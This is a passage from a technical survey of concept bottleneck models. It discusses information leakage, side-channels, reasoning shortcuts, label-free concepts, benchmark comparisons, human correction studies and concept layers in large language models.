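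Some of a CEM's good response to corrections may come from leakage. A correction selects whichever vector, "present" or "absent", matches the truth. A network trained with corrections can learn to put more information about the label into the vector likely to be selected. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on CUB and one synthetic dataset but not on three others. They conclude that a poor response to corrections is a sure sign of leakage, but a good response does not rule it out.

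### Adding the missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training loss, which requires each activation to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. An activation could even encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the loss.

The paper's minimal CBM adds the missing requirement. For yes-or-no concepts, training adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each activation $z_j$ and includes the penalty

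$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - t_j\big)^2,$$

where the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. In the garment example, activations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.81 correspond to logits of 4.6, 2.2 and 1.5. The penalty pulls all three towards 3, and the noise obscures whatever difference remains. To confirm a concept, a person puts in 3, the value the encoder learned to produce, so there is no need for the 95th percentile of the training logits.

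If the penalty works perfectly, accuracy on these garments cannot exceed 60%. The penalty also can't reach zero when a concept is hard to see. The encoder's best guess about a bird's hidden crown depends on the rest of the bird, so the activation for the crown will still carry information about other concepts. Models of statistical dependence are designed to make this kind of inference, and an information measure may be unable to distinguish it from leakage.

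In February 2026, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, proposed a broader penalty. With $Z$ for the hidden features that the encoder computes before the concepts, training maximises

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

The last term penalises all information that the concept layer $C$ holds about the input $X$, and the other two preserve the information needed for the concepts and the label. Galliamov and colleagues tested two approximations of this objective on several existing models. On CUB, the better approximation for each model raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained soft CBM and from 76.1% to 77.7% for the autoregressive model. On aPY, a set of everyday objects and animals, the soft model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, were mixed, and the autoregressive model's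 accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.9% even with the better approximation.

Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and more effective corrections. The gains in accuracy may have come from the penalty reducing overfitting. They are not evidence of less leakage, because removing a source of extra information would normally reduce accuracy. The objective also rewards information about the label whether or not it belongs to the concepts, so when the concept set is incomplete, the terms conflict and $\beta$ determines which has more influence.

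### Limiting a side-channel

A side-channel at least makes it explicit that the concepts are not enough, but the task predictor may stop using them. Debot and Marra describe a linear predictor whose final calculation is easy to follow but doesn't use the concepts, because one unnamed input already encodes the answer.

CREAM discourages this with dropout. During training, it switches off the whole side-channel with a probability $p$, so the model has to practise predicting from the concepts alone. To check the result, Kalampalikis and colleagues calculate concept channel importance,

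$$\text{CCI} = \frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c + \phi_y},$$

where $\phi_c$ and $\phi_y$ are the contributions of the concepts and the side-channel. Each contribution is an average of two gains, one from adding the channel when the other is missing and one from adding it when the other is present. The actual measure uses prediction loss, but invented accuracies are easier to follow:

| Available to the model | Little dropout | More dropout |
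|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Concepts only | 57% | 57% |
| Side-channel only | 85% | 40% |
| Both | 92% | 92% |
| CCI | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With little dropout, the concepts contribute $\tfrac12[(57-10)+(92-85)] = 27$ points and the side-channel contributes 55. With more dropout, the contributions are 49.5 and 32.5. This is a real improvement because the side-channel no longer duplicates what the concepts already provide, but in both cases it adds 35 points that the concepts cannot supply.

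Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend a CCI above 0.5, which models with almost no dropout did not reach. On the garments with season concepts, corrections improved accuracy more when the CCI was higher. Heavy dropout slightly reduced accuracy when the concepts were complete and barely reduced it when they were incomplete.

An average over the dataset can hide large differences between classes. In CREAM, the side-channel was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which have their own concepts, but varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots. A user who sees a CCI of 0.6 might assume that concepts mostly explain each prediction, when they fully explain "dress" but don't explain any of the choice between "shirt" and "pullover".

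Debot and Marra's independence score measures how often a prediction stays the same when the side-channel no longer depends on the input. On these garments, CREAM is right 92.4% of the time with its side-channel. If predictions from concepts alone can be right at most 60% of the time, the two sets of predictions must differ for at least 32.4% of the garments, so the score cannot exceed 67.6% unless CREAM's accuracy falls.

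Espinosa Zarlenga defends side-channels on different grounds. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in his hybrid CBM, which has 500 unnamed activations, with those in the independently trained CBM. On average, the two models shared 4.31 inputs, about the same as the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the extra training on true concepts, the hybrid shared only 2.01. He asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the independent model does.

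The comparison shows that the hybrid uses its named concepts sensibly, but it is weaker evidence about the whole prediction, because hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The hybrid was also far more accurate than the independent model, so the unnamed activations must have changed the answer for many birds.

### Letting corrections reach the residual

In most models with a side-channel, correcting a concept does not change the side-channel. If the side-channel also contains evidence about that concept, the task predictor then receives conflicting information. Marcou and colleagues address this in the residual stochastic CBM of October 2026, which models the concepts and the unnamed residual variables with one Gaussian distribution. Correcting a concept then updates the residual variables in the same way as the SCBM updates related concepts.

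The table gives accuracy in per cent, before corrections, with most of the concepts removed.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Hard CBM | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| SCBM | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Black-box | 64.8 | 92.5 |

Modelling relations among the named concepts barely helped the SCBM, since those relations cannot replace a missing concept. The residual variables supplied the missing information. As Marcou and colleagues corrected the bird concepts, the new model's accuracy rose above 90%, higher than the true concepts alone allow.

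The covariance may not be the cause of this. The model's loss also includes Espinosa Zarlenga's term, which penalizes errors made after all the concepts have been corrected. When Marcou and colleagues removed this term and used 500 residual variables, corrections hardly changed the accuracy, even though they could still affect the residual through the covariance. Corrections worked well again when the term was restored. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, which has the term but no covariance, also responds well to corrections. Testing a version with the term but no link between concepts and residual would show how much the link adds.

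Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance for a given image can be too weak to move the residual much. When a correction does move the residual, it changes quantities that have no names, so the person who made the correction cannot check whether the change was sensible.

### When the image sets the weights

In the C2BM, every class score is a weighted sum of named concepts only, but the network computes the weights from the image. For example, if "Tops" is exactly 1 in two photographs, the network could give it a weight of 4 in the "T-shirt" score and 1 in the "pullover" score for one photograph, and reverse those weights for the other. The concept values are perfect and the sums are easy to read, but the image determines the class through the weights. Neither of Parisini and colleagues' scores would detect this, because the concept activations contain no extra information.

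The effect is visible in the garments without season concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with side-channels from their definition of leakage, but the subtraction is still informative.

| Model | Accuracy | Points above 60% | What can carry the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | 52.3 | 0 | Nothing (hard concepts) |
| SCBM | 57.7 | 0 | Nothing (hard concepts) |
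| CREAM, no side-channel | 57.1 | 0 | The activation of "Tops", in principle |
| Plain soft CBM | 91.2 | 31.2 | Exact values of all the activations |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | 90.7 | 30.7 | Concept embeddings |
| C2BM | 92.0 | 32.0 | Weights set by the image |
| CREAM | 92.4 | 32.4 | Side-channel |

The autoregressive CBM and the SCBM both link their concepts and stay below the ceiling, so linking concepts does not by itself let information bypass them. The causal models do let information bypass the concepts, through the embeddings and weights they use to compute the relations. A designer could prevent this in the C2BM by learning one fixed set of weights, but then the same 60% ceiling would apply.

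This route is easier to miss than an ordinary side-channel because the explanation looks complete. Reporting how much the weights vary between images with the same concept values would at least warn the reader.

### Right answers from wrong meanings

A model can rely entirely on its concepts and still mislead if the concepts do not mean what their names suggest. This problem, called a reasoning shortcut, can arise even when the rules are correct.

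Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits only from the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 4 = 7. It could read every 2 as a 1, every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3, and still get both sums right, because 1 + 4 = 5 and 4 + 3 = 7. But given a 2 and a 4, it would answer 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 6. Correcting a digit could also make the answer worse. If a person told the network that the second digit in 2 + 3 is a 3, its answer would change from the correct 5 to 1 + 3 = 4.

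More varied data can help. Adding the pair 2 + 2 = 4 to the training set would force the network to read a 2 correctly, which would then determine how it reads the other digits. But some shortcuts remain no matter how much data is added. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a car has to stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a model that confuses the two will make the right decision in every possible scene. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that such errors are hard to spot from the predictions alone.

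The direct remedy is to label the concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to establish what that digit looks like. Labelling ten images takes little effort, but this presumably works less well for concepts whose examples look very different from one another.

Relations can also help if they treat the confused concepts differently. Suppose the designer specifies that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and the model already recognises green lights. If the model reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian, it will break the rule in any scene with a pedestrian and a green light. A correlation between pedestrians and red lights would not help, because it stays the same when the two concepts are swapped.

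The danger is greater when the model also learns the rules. For example, it could label red lights "green", learn to stop at "green", and be right every time. A readable rule is therefore no evidence that its concepts have their usual meanings. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which training recovers both the intended concepts and the intended rules. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several countermeasures combined.

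### A missing concept can reverse a relation

An incomplete concept set can also make a relation between correctly named concepts misleading. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveller who descends from the equator to half the Earth's radius halves the distance to both poles, measured along a sphere at that depth. If one distance were corrected after this descent, a model that had learned only the surface relation would shift its estimate of the other in the wrong direction.

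One test for a missing concept, such as depth, extracts unnamed features from a network's activations and compares them with the named concepts. For example, it flags a feature that points the same way as two concepts that point in opposite directions. The comparison gives most weight to directions that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the resulting score was higher for the round Earth ($p = 0.005$), while a comparison that ignored the task found no significant difference ($p = 0.12$). The test can show that a concept is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is.

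### Concepts labelled by other models

Label-free CBMs get their concept values from a vision-language model such as CLIP, so the concept names may be wrong from the start. In the two-level model of Panousis and colleagues, which relies on CLIP, most attributes did not match the human labels for CUB. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes that most work on label-free CBMs does not examine the quality of the concepts, and that even accurate concepts are not necessarily interpretable.

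In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (March 2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues showed that many label-free CBMs hardly depend on the concept names. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. With either list, a linear CBM still classified more than 85% of the images correctly on ImageNet100, a dataset with 100 object classes.

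The reason is simple algebra. These models compute the concept scores as $W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the image's vector, and then apply a linear classifier $W_f$. The result is

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),$$

an ordinary linear classifier on the image vector. Suppose the vector has two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the "concepts" happen to be $a + b$ and $a - b$. A class that depends only on $a$ can recover it as half their sum, whatever names the two concepts have. With enough different concepts, the classifier can recover the whole vector.

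Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear layer into the concept encoder so that the two steps no longer merge. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. The model with relevant concepts scored 85.5%, so the one with random strings must still have scored about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The nonlinear layer makes the names matter more but doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on their meanings.

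The nonlinear CBM reached 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier with no concepts. Tapli and colleagues raised the CBM's result to 85.5% by training it to imitate the linear classifier's scores. They warn that this imitation needs further checks for leakage, since it might teach the model to encode information about the labels outside the listed concepts.

The Graph CBM's layers include a nonlinear function, so adding them to a label-free model also prevents it from collapsing exactly into a linear classifier. But the graph can still pass meaningless scores from one concept to another. Wang and Paschke's tree protected better against random phrases, as long as each node had few of them.

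Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a list of concepts before training. They turn the 100 strongest concept scores for each image into probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and at most 4.61 when none does. On ImageNet100, entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for human-written attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check can reject a useless list, but it does not test individual labels. "A loud, harsh cry" could easily pass if CLIP associates the phrase with a few species, even though a photograph cannot show a sound.

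## Comparison with black-box networks and plain concept bottleneck models

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own design against a few others. Kalampalikis and colleagues also built one of the models they tested, CREAM, but they compared it with five other kinds of concept model. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one image network, froze it, and trained every concept model on its output. Their benchmark covers only some of the families, leaving out message passing, rule-based models and R-CBMs.

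### Accuracy on shared image networks

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over several runs. The row for true concepts gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that receives the correct concept labels. A dash means the benchmark has no result.

| Model | Garments, with seasons | Bird species | Bird concepts | Smiling faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 84.5 |
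| Black-box | 92.7 | 74.9 | – | 78.5 |
| Plain CBM | 92.0 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 79.3 |
| Plain CBM with side-channel | 92.2 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 79.6 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 90.7 | 67.0 | 94.2 | 81.4 |
| SCBM (Gaussian) | 90.8 | 70.6 | 90.3 | 76.6 |
| CREAM, no side-channel | 92.3 | 71.1 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| CREAM | 92.4 | 72.9 | 86.8 | 80.9 |
| C2BM | 92.0 | – | – | 76.2 |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | 90.3 | – | – | 81.5 |
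| Causal CGM, learned graph | 67.9 | – | – | 81.7 |

On the bird data, relations between concepts lowered species accuracy. The plain CBM came within about one percentage point of the black-box network. The best relational model, CREAM, was two points below the black-box network and needed a side-channel to reach that accuracy. A plain CBM with a side-channel did better than CREAM, so the relations did not help CREAM's accuracy.

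The models rank differently on the bird concepts. The plain CBM identified the most birds correctly of the models without a side-channel but got the fewest concepts right, and the autoregressive model did the reverse. The plain model's 80.9% concept accuracy is at most about five points better than answering "absent" to every question. Because each of the 27 exclusive groups has at most one true concept, that answer would be right at least 85 times out of 112, or 76% of the time. Either of the two hard models would better serve a user who wants to check the concepts behind a prediction, even though both misidentify more birds.

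On CelebA, where the task was to detect a smile from seven facial attributes, both versions of the Causal CGM, the autoregressive model and CREAM beat the black-box network by two to three points. This is weak evidence that relations improve accuracy in general, because the concept models also learned from labels the black-box network never received, such as "mouth slightly open". Extra labels help most when images are scarce, and Kalampalikis and colleagues fine-tuned the image network for this task on only 5,000 photographs. The plain CBM had the same labels and gained less than one point, so relations may account for some of the other models' larger gains. But the SCBM and the C2BM, which also model relations, came last.

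Accuracy can also stay high when the concepts contribute little. After Kalampalikis and colleagues removed 55% of CREAM's concepts, it still identified nearly as many birds because the side-channel compensated for the missing concepts. With little dropout on the side-channel, the concepts contributed more than the side-channel only until about 40% of them had been removed, but with heavy dropout they still contributed more after 90% had been removed.

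How far plain CBMs trail black-box networks depends heavily on the image network and the dataset. Tapli and colleagues trained plain CBMs to imitate a linear classifier, testing several image networks and using several vision-language models to score the concepts. On ImageNet100, with the best vision-language model for each image network, the CBM trailed the classifier by 1.2 points with an older image network (90.1% against 91.3%) and by 0.4 points with a recent one (96.1% against 96.6%). On Places365, the CBM reached 35.4% and the classifier 47.3%.

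### Why published results disagree

Accuracy on CUB varies more between papers than between families of models. In the studies described earlier, the plain CBM with soft or logit activations scored between 56.8% and 80.1% on different versions of the dataset. The next table shows three relational models' accuracy on bird species, in per cent, from the papers that introduced them and two later comparisons.

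| Model | Original paper | Park's comparison | CREAM benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | 81.7 | – | 67.0 |
| SCBM | 69.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 81.2 | 69.7 | no satisfactory result |

The SCBM's results agree closely, but the autoregressive model scored almost 15 points below its original result. It was very unlikely to match that result in a benchmark where even the black-box network reached only 74.9%. Kalampalikis and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small image network, and took their code for the autoregressive model from the SCBM's developers rather than from the autoregressive model's developers.

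They also tried to include the energy-based model but could not get satisfactory results in their set-up. Park got it to run, but its accuracy was more than 11 points below the original figure. That figure may still be correct, since the model searches for a low-energy combination at test time and may depend on careful tuning, but a user would have the same difficulty reproducing it.

The tuning in the CREAM benchmark favours CREAM. Kalampalikis and colleagues searched for good settings for CREAM on each dataset, but ran the competing models with the settings their designers had proposed. This may have lowered the score of the Causal CGM with a learned graph, which was 67.9% on the garment dataset, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs. In its designers' experiments, the learned-graph version scored at most about two points below a plain CBM.

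Two studies that compared the Causal CGM with a black-box network on CelebA reached different results, but both can be right because they measured different things. The model's designers averaged accuracy over all the concepts and the task, and found it slightly less accurate than the black-box network. Kalampalikis and colleagues used a different set of attributes and measured only whether the model detected a smile, and found it more accurate.

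### Time and memory

Kalampalikis and colleagues timed 20 training steps for each model after a short warm-up. The figures are multiples of the plain CBM's time on the same hardware. The Causal CGM runs only on CPUs, because its operations for finding cycles and ordering the graph have no GPU version. CREAM appears twice so that each model can be compared with it on the same hardware.

| Model | Hardware | Garments, with seasons | Birds | Faces |
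|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Graphics processor | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Autoregressive CBM | Graphics processor | 7.9 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| SCBM | Graphics processor | 28.0 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| C2BM | Graphics processor | 15.1 | – | 2.8 |
| CREAM | Ordinary processor | 6.6 | – | 2.0 |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | Ordinary processor | 8.5 | – | 2.2 |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | Ordinary processor | 20.2 | – | 2.2 |

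CREAM needs the least computation of the relational models because its mask only deletes connections from an ordinary layer. The autoregressive model computes its concepts one after another, so its disadvantage is greatest with 112 bird concepts. The SCBM's factor is larger for 11 garment concepts than for 112 bird concepts, probably because the garment model's image network is so small that any added calculation dominates the total. The factors are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much computation relations would add to a large network.

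The benchmark lists identical times, standard deviations and memory use, to three decimal places, for the autoregressive model and the SCBM on the face data, which suggests a copying error.

These figures cover single training steps, not the number of steps a model needs or the time it takes to make a prediction. In tests by its designers, the SCBM predicted about as fast as a hard CBM, so its extra computation is mainly in training.

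The models differ more in memory use. On the garments with seasons, the Causal CGM needed 41 times as much memory as the plain CBM when it was given a graph, and 1,139 times as much when it learned the graph. CREAM needed 1.3 times as much on the same processors. On graphics processors, no model used more than 1.3 times the plain CBM's memory, except the C2BM, which used 1.9 times as much on the faces.

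Neither causal model has a result for the 112 bird concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues found the Causal CGM too slow for a graph of that size. The C2BM could not run because it requires a graph without cycles, and the benchmark's bird graph has edges in both directions. A designer could run the C2BM on the bird concepts by choosing a direction for each edge, but the choice would be arbitrary.

### Corrections in the same benchmark

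Kalampalikis and colleagues then corrected concepts in random order, using the dataset's labels. They put true values into the hard models and used the 5th and 95th percentiles for the soft ones. In CREAM they corrected only concepts directly connected to a class, and in the causal models they avoided correcting both a parent and its child.

More corrections usually helped. Apart from the plain CBM's fall to the 60% ceiling on the garments without seasons, there were three exceptions:

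- On the birds, some corrections lowered the accuracy of both the plain CBM and the SCBM.
- On the faces, the C2BM hardly changed until more than five of the seven concepts were correct.
- On the garments with seasons, the Causal CGM with a learned graph stayed well behind until most of the concepts were correct.

After corrections, the Causal CGM also passed 84.5% on the faces, more than a linear classifier achieves with the true concepts. Its concept embeddings still carried information from the photograph. CREAM improved steadily and matched the true-concept classifier once all seven facial attributes were correct. A side-channel seemed to reduce the losses that came with many corrections on the birds and the faces.

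The SCBM's losses on CUB conflict with the results of its designers and of Park. In both sets of experiments, corrections quickly raised its accuracy on that dataset, and in Park's, making them in random order only slowed the gain. The results may differ because the groups set the corrected logits differently. The SCBM's designers chose them with a confidence region, while Kalampalikis and colleagues mention only inserting the true values.

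Correcting "Clothes" and "Goods" hardly changed the accuracy of either CREAM or the Causal CGM with a supplied graph. An arrow in a graph can therefore allow corrections to pass along it yet have little influence on the predictions.

### When people make the corrections

In all these experiments, a program looked up the right answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people decide which concepts to change. In one study they asked 363 people to judge whether emails were fraudulent, and in another they asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart.

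Each participant classified ten items without feedback. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. They assigned each participant to one of four conditions, and the table shows the percentage of items that participants in each condition classified correctly.

| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
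| Predicted class and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The same, with concepts the user could change | 83 | 83 |

The second row represents a black-box network, since people saw only the model's answer. Showing the concepts as well raised accuracy by two to four points, too little to be statistically significant in either study. Any support from the model beat no support on the emails, but only the two conditions with concepts beat no support on the sparrows.

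Concepts were more useful for catching the model's errors about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. On the sparrows, seeing the concepts did not significantly help people catch the model's errors.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised this group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the predicted class alone. The people who used the controls may simply have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. They think corrections helped with the sparrows because the task was unfamiliar and the concepts, such as "striped chest", were easy to see. By contrast, people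 can disagree about whether an email contains "time pressure".

People did aim their corrections at the model's mistakes. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But they left two thirds of the wrong concepts alone, whereas a simulated user corrects every concept it is given. Simulations also can't measure the effect on trust. People who used the controls gave slightly lower ratings of whether the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the predicted class.

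The sparrow study's comparison with unaided people has a weakness. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, reached a less favourable result with a smaller sample. They asked 12 doctors and trainees with experience of skin disease to diagnose ten photographs each, using a model that had 22 clinical concepts and diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. The participants were right 78.6% of the time if they corrected any concepts and 78.0% if they did not. The study had no group without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

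In their other study, Furby and colleagues had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. They tested one model that was 98.9% accurate and another that was 81.3% accurate. With the more accurate model, people chose the right move 84.6% of the time when they saw only its advice and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, showing people the concepts helped significantly, but letting them change the concepts did not. Even when they saw the concepts, people would have done better by always following the more accurate model's advice.

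In both studies, people's corrections usually made the concept values more accurate but not the model's own prediction. The main exception was the weaker Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models give weight to different concepts. For example, a doctor may spend effort correcting a concept that the task predictor barely uses.

Neither pair of studies tested relations between concepts. Participants saw a list, and changing one concept did not change the others. A fifth condition in the sparrow study, in which marking "striped chest" also updated the other five concepts, would have shown whether people find such updates welcome or confusing. Propagating corrections saves a lot of work in simulations, but these studies did not test whether it does so for users.

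### Explaining a black-box network afterwards

Researchers can also produce explanations for a black-box network after training it. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the score. Researchers can also train concept probes, as Koh and colleagues did on the bird data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of both methods. A probe shows that information about a concept can be extracted from the network, but not that the network uses it. A saliency map often measures how the score reacts to tiny changes in the input, which may not match any change a person cares about.

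Concept models answer different questions, as the case of a bird photograph shows.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the photograph affected the score most? | Saliency map |
| Do the network's internal numbers contain the crown colour? | Concept probe |
| How would the score change if the crown were marked yellow? | Any concept bottleneck model |
| Which other concepts would that correction change? | Concept graph that propagates corrections |
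| Could the model ever name this species without a yellow crown? | Fixed set of rules |

A saliency map of a warbler may highlight the head without showing whether the network responded to its colour, its shape or the leaves behind it. A CBM can identify the colour, but its encoder is still a black box, so someone who wants to know why it predicted "yellow crown" needs a saliency map, which is easy to combine with a CBM.

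Furby and colleagues gave half of the doctors saliency maps in addition to the concepts. These doctors were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others, but with six people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). They also made only 11 changes to the concepts, compared with 82 by the others, and none of the 11 was a straightforward correction of an error. The study had no group with saliency maps alone, so it doesn't compare a concept model with a black-box network explained afterwards.

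Explanations are less useful when they are too long. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants preferred to see at most 32 concepts, but a linear classifier on CUB uses 112 for every species. Relations can make an explanation shorter or much longer. In CREAM's garment graph, "T-shirt" depends directly on one concept, which depends on one other. But 112 concepts allow $112 \times 111 = 12{,}432$ possible arrows, and a covariance matrix has a separate entry for each of the 6,216 pairs.

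In a sparse graph, the explanation for one prediction grows with the number of parents per concept and the length of the paths. If the class and every concept have $p$ parents and the paths have $d$ steps, a reader may have to trace up to

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^d$$

concepts. With three parents and three steps, the total is 39, already above the preferred 32.

A set of rules can be shorter or longer than a list of weights. The rule "yellow and not round" uses only two concepts. But determining whether an odd number of $n$ concepts are true, which extends the XOR task, takes $2^{n-1}$ rules if each rule joins its conditions with "and". Ten concepts require 512 rules, each containing all ten concepts. A graph or a set of rules therefore makes a prediction easier to follow only when the task has a simple structure.

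### Concept layers in language models

The relational models in earlier sections are small by the standards of current AI. Their largest concept sets had several hundred members, and Park's timing tests went up to 900 concepts. Some used large image collections such as ImageNet, usually with a frozen image network that someone else had trained. The R-CBM handled a graph of about 41,000 words, but only by ignoring most of the possible groundings.

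Recent work on language models has applied concept-based prediction at a larger scale, but has not made similar progress on relations between concepts. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), research on language models has only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a model's core structure. Early versions classified text. The Text Bottleneck Model had to query GPT-4 several times for each text, which limited its tests to samples of 250. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removed the need for these queries, allowing the use of datasets of more than 500,000 texts, and extended the approach to text generation.

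Another approach adds concepts to a model that has already been trained. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes splitting a language model in two, converting the internal vector at the split into scores for a list of concepts, and passing the result to the rest of the model. In its example, a model assesses credit applications, and a user lowers the influence of the concept "Politics" to reduce bias.

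*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept layers at several depths of a language model, but the model learns these concepts without a list of names to match. Anyone inspecting a concept therefore has to work out its meaning, as with the hidden classes in Park's LC-CBM.

The largest example in this group is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It has more than 33,000 named concepts. A language model proposed the names from millions of documents, and a smaller network then labelled the training text.

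Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its learned vector. The second sum has the same form but covers a larger set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Since the last layer is linear, the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any word.

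The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training has to work out where. It combines the activations $k_{i,t}$ at the different positions $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t}).$$

Activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two positions give $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, and an activation near 1 at a single position is enough to satisfy the label.

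Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, using 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. Steerling-8B scored higher than two older models and well below the best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on the scores, because the models also differ in their training data and architecture.

Smaller experiments come closer to doing so. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer shifted the curve of performance against scale by a small, fixed amount, rather than imposing a penalty that grew. In the smallest models the concept layer holds 89% of the parameters, against about 4% in Steerling-8B. But they had no version of Steerling-8B without concepts, so their conclusion at the largest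 size is an extrapolation.

They also report that the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the word scores, measured by the size of the contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contribute 0.2 to a word's score, unnamed ones 0.7 and the remainder 0.1, the concept layer's share is 90%, but a reader can name the reasons for only 20% of the score.

The automatic concept names did fairly well in a test with people. Nine annotators looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts, and 55% of their responses rated the words as forming a recognisable concept, while 17% rated them as incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The test measured whether the names fit the words, but not whether the model activates each concept at the right moment.

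Steerling-8B has no edges between its concepts. Its final layer adds up their contributions, much as a plain CBM with a linear task predictor does, and changing one concept's activation there does not change the others. Users can also steer the model by adding a concept's vector at earlier layers. This may change other concepts, but the effect passes through ordinary layers, and no graph or rule shows which concepts it will affect.
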